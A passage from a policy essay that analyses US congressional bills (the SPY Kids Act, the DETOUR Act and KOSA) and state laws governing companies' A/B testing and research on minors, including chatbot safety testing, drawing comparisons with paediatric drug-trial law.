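The ban applies only if the platform knows that a user is a minor, and the bill defines "know" as having "actual knowledge" or having "acted in willful disregard". A birth date on the account would normally give the platform actual knowledge. Willful disregard is harder to prove. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court would probably want evidence that the company believed the user was highly likely to be a minor and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

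Suppose a fourteen-year-old signs up with a false birth date, and the platform's age-estimation software rates her as very likely under 17. If managers see this rating and switch the software off before choosing accounts for an experiment, that looks like wilful disregard. Never having had such software probably doesn't count as wilful disregard.

Several other parts of the KIDS Act use a lower standard, under which a regulator would have to show only that the platform "should have known", meaning that a reasonably diligent company would have found out. A platform might therefore have to give this girl the default safety settings for minors but still be free to experiment on her.

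The weaker standard matters a good deal for A/B tests because many children lie about their age. Suppose a platform has ten million users under 17, of whom three million claim to be adults. If it excludes every account with a minor's birth date and tests 5 per cent of the rest, about 150,000 minors would still be in the test. The platform could not study them separately because it would not know which users they were, so the ban would leave them exposed and make harm to them harder to notice. The "should have known" standard has a drawback too, since companies might demand identity documents from everyone to be safe.

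### Three experiments under the SPY Kids Act

Suppose a company wants to run three tests on users of its video app who registered as fifteen-year-olds. In the first, half of them get a feature that starts another video when one ends, and the company measures whether they stay longer. The ban clearly forbids this test because it is product research for engagement.

The company could still give the feature to every fifteen-year-old at once. Other parts of the KIDS Act would require settings that limit features causing compulsive use, but would not require a test first. Meyer's criticism of people who object to experiments but accept untested launches applies here. Still, the ban would make it harder for a company to find the version of autoplay that keeps teenagers up latest, because it could not compare versions on them.

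In the second test, the company compares two versions of an alert that its app shows when a teenager searches for methods of self-harm. The company will use the results only to choose the safer version, so the exception applies and the company doesn't need a parent's permission, the teenager's assent or outside review.

That seems fine for comparing two sensible wordings of a message, but the exception depends on the purpose of the research and sets no limit on its risk. The SPY Kids Act would treat a test the same way if a company withheld an existing alert from half of its suicidal teenage users to find out whether the alert works. An ethics board would want to know what happens to the teenagers without the alert. Koko's study of young people at risk also had a safety purpose, and the main complaint about it was that nobody independent had asked such questions.

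The third test, in which the app hides cruel comments from half the group, is harder to judge because the company expects teenagers both to feel better and to use the app more. The bill allows the research only if it is "used solely" to improve safety or for another permitted aim, so what the company does with the results seems to matter more than what it hoped for. The test is probably lawful if the safety team decides whether to launch the feature based on reports of bullying, but probably not if a product manager also relies on the increase in viewing time.

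A jump in late-night use may be a sign of harm, so a company could not comply just by refusing to measure time spent. It would need to write down the purpose in advance and keep the results away from the people responsible for growth. A regulator could not tell from outside whether it had done so. Facebook's emotion experiment had mixed motives of this kind. Under the SPY Kids Act, Facebook would have had to exclude the users it knew were under 17 or give up the commercial motive.

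The FTC could seek penalties and court orders for violations, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents, but neither would normally know about a test before it began.

### What drug law learned about leaving children out

Medicine has already tried protecting children by keeping them out of research. For much of the twentieth century, companies tested most drugs only on adults, and doctors guessed the dose for children. In the 1950s newborns died from the antibiotic chloramphenicol because their livers could not break it down fast enough. In the 1960s the paediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans", and three decades later most drug labels still lacked adequate information about their use in children.

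In 1997, Congress began offering companies six more months of protection from generic competitors if they carried out paediatric studies the FDA asked for. The FDA then tried to require these studies, but a federal court ruled in 2002 that it lacked the authority. Congress granted that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. The FDA can waive the requirement, for example when a disease does not occur in children, or postpone the studies until there is enough evidence from adults. Congress made both the reward and the requirement permanent in 2012, and more than 1,000 drug labels have since gained information about children.

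Such trials revealed a risk of antidepressants that doctors had not known about, despite prescribing the drugs to children for years. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 trials with about 4,400 children and adolescents, some of which companies had run to earn the extra protection. About 4 per cent of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide, so the FDA would have learned little from counting only deaths. The FDA ordered its strongest warning for the drugs. Researchers still argue about whether the warning did more good than harm, because fewer depressed teenagers got treatment afterwards.

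Chatbots are fairly similar in one respect. Teenagers already use them, so a rule that only stops companies from studying teenagers would leave teenagers using products tested on adults.

The comparison with drug trials fails in other respects. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the SPY Kids Act would ban the testing but still allow the product to be sold. Paediatric trials also have review boards, parental permission and assent, and they are run to find out whether children benefit, whereas children lose nothing if a company never learns which notification is hardest to ignore. The drug precedent is therefore a strong argument against the November 2025 draft, which would have obstructed safety research, but a much weaker one against the text that the House passed.

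### The case for each approach

Miller-Meeks presents the ban as a way to limit how companies profit from children, and notes that the main social platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to users under 18 in 2022. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, said in December 2025 that he was pleased her bill had become bipartisan (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*). At the same session he attacked several of the other bills for stopping states from doing more. A ban is also simple, because the FTC would not need to judge thousands of research plans and no company could rely on a consent form that neither parent nor child had read.

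A company worried about liability may study minors less, even where it is allowed to. In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal research that found Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls who had them. The public learned this only because Facebook had done the research. In September 2025 other whistleblowers told a Senate panel that Meta's lawyers had suppressed research into children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied. The SPY Kids Act's safety exception would allow both kinds of research, but the Act would not require either. A cautious lawyer could still advise against any study whose results might also be useful for marketing.

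The DETOUR Act comes closest to the ordinary rules for research, and it would apply to any large enough chatbot or social network. ChatGPT far exceeded the size threshold in April 2025, so OpenAI would have needed a board's approval and users' consent for its A/B test, assuming the test counted as behavioural research. A board with the power to refuse might have asked why the test didn't measure sycophancy.

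One objection to the DETOUR Act's consent requirement is that large companies run so many tests that asking users to consent to each one would be tiresome, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. Ordinary review boards can sometimes waive consent, but the Act's boards cannot, so in this respect it is stricter than the rules for universities. The Act also does not cover companies below its threshold, so a new companion app with two million lonely teenagers could experiment on them without these restrictions. Lowering the threshold for services that minors use and letting boards waive consent for trivial tests would fix much of this.

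KOSA's guidance on research would be easy to adopt and revise, but also easy to ignore. It looks stronger alongside the Senate bill's duty of care, which would require platforms to use "reasonable care" when designing features, to prevent certain harms to minors. A platform would struggle to show such care if it had never examined how a feature affects teenagers. The duty would therefore give companies a reason to look for harm, which is the closest any of the three bills comes to the drug-law approach. It would not ensure that they did this research ethically, and binding rules on consent and review would help with that.

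The technology industry and free-speech advocates have fought KOSA hard, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Most of the public argument has been about the duty of care, the override of state laws and age checks, with little of it about research. The research ban could still be challenged in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that limits on the use of certain information can raise First Amendment problems, depending on whether they target particular content and whether they affect only commercial speech.

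### Where the bills stand

The House approved the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The House had removed the duty of care from its version of the Kids Online Safety Act, but on August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved a version that kept it (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the committee advanced four proposals in all, which together dealt with addictive design and AI chatbots, and several senators had called the House package "toothless".

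Shortly before the October recess, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. Roll Call reported that members of both chambers treat the duty of care as a red line. In November some senators hoped to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. But Mollenkamp (2026) explained in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the measure they had attached would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms. That measure is separate from KOSA and the SPY Kids Act. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

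None of the three versions of the DETOUR Act reached a committee vote, and the KIDS Act has no equivalent of the review boards that the DETOUR Act proposed.

### State rules on testing and audits

States have moved faster than Congress on chatbots, though mostly by regulating what a chatbot must do. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors to take breaks. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. An earlier version would have required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

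Another California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, eating disorders or drug use, among other things. It came close to requiring tests before release, because a company could hardly have known whether it complied without them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that its broad restrictions might in effect ban minors from using these products.

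In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media backed a joint ballot proposal in California that called for independent audits of chatbots for risks to children, with reports to the state's attorney general. OpenAI's support suggests that at least one large developer would accept outside audits, though a company that helps write a rule can also influence how strict they are.

Utah instead rewards companies for producing evidence, as the 1997 drug law did. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which covers users of all ages, gives a company a defence against certain legal claims if it follows a written safety policy. Among other things, the policy must provide for testing before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would. That standard is ambitious, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to run the tests,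 or an ethics board to approve tests that involve real patients.

A state that wanted to require child-safety assessments would have to draft the law carefully to avoid violating the First Amendment. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, modelled on the British one, required companies to assess the risks to children before offering them a new online service. In August 2024 a federal appeals court kept that requirement blocked because it probably violated the First Amendment by making companies give opinions about harmful content. A requirement to measure how often a chatbot gives a child instructions for self-harm might face the same objection. A state could ask for test results instead of opinions, but a court might still find that the state was choosing which speech counts as harmful.
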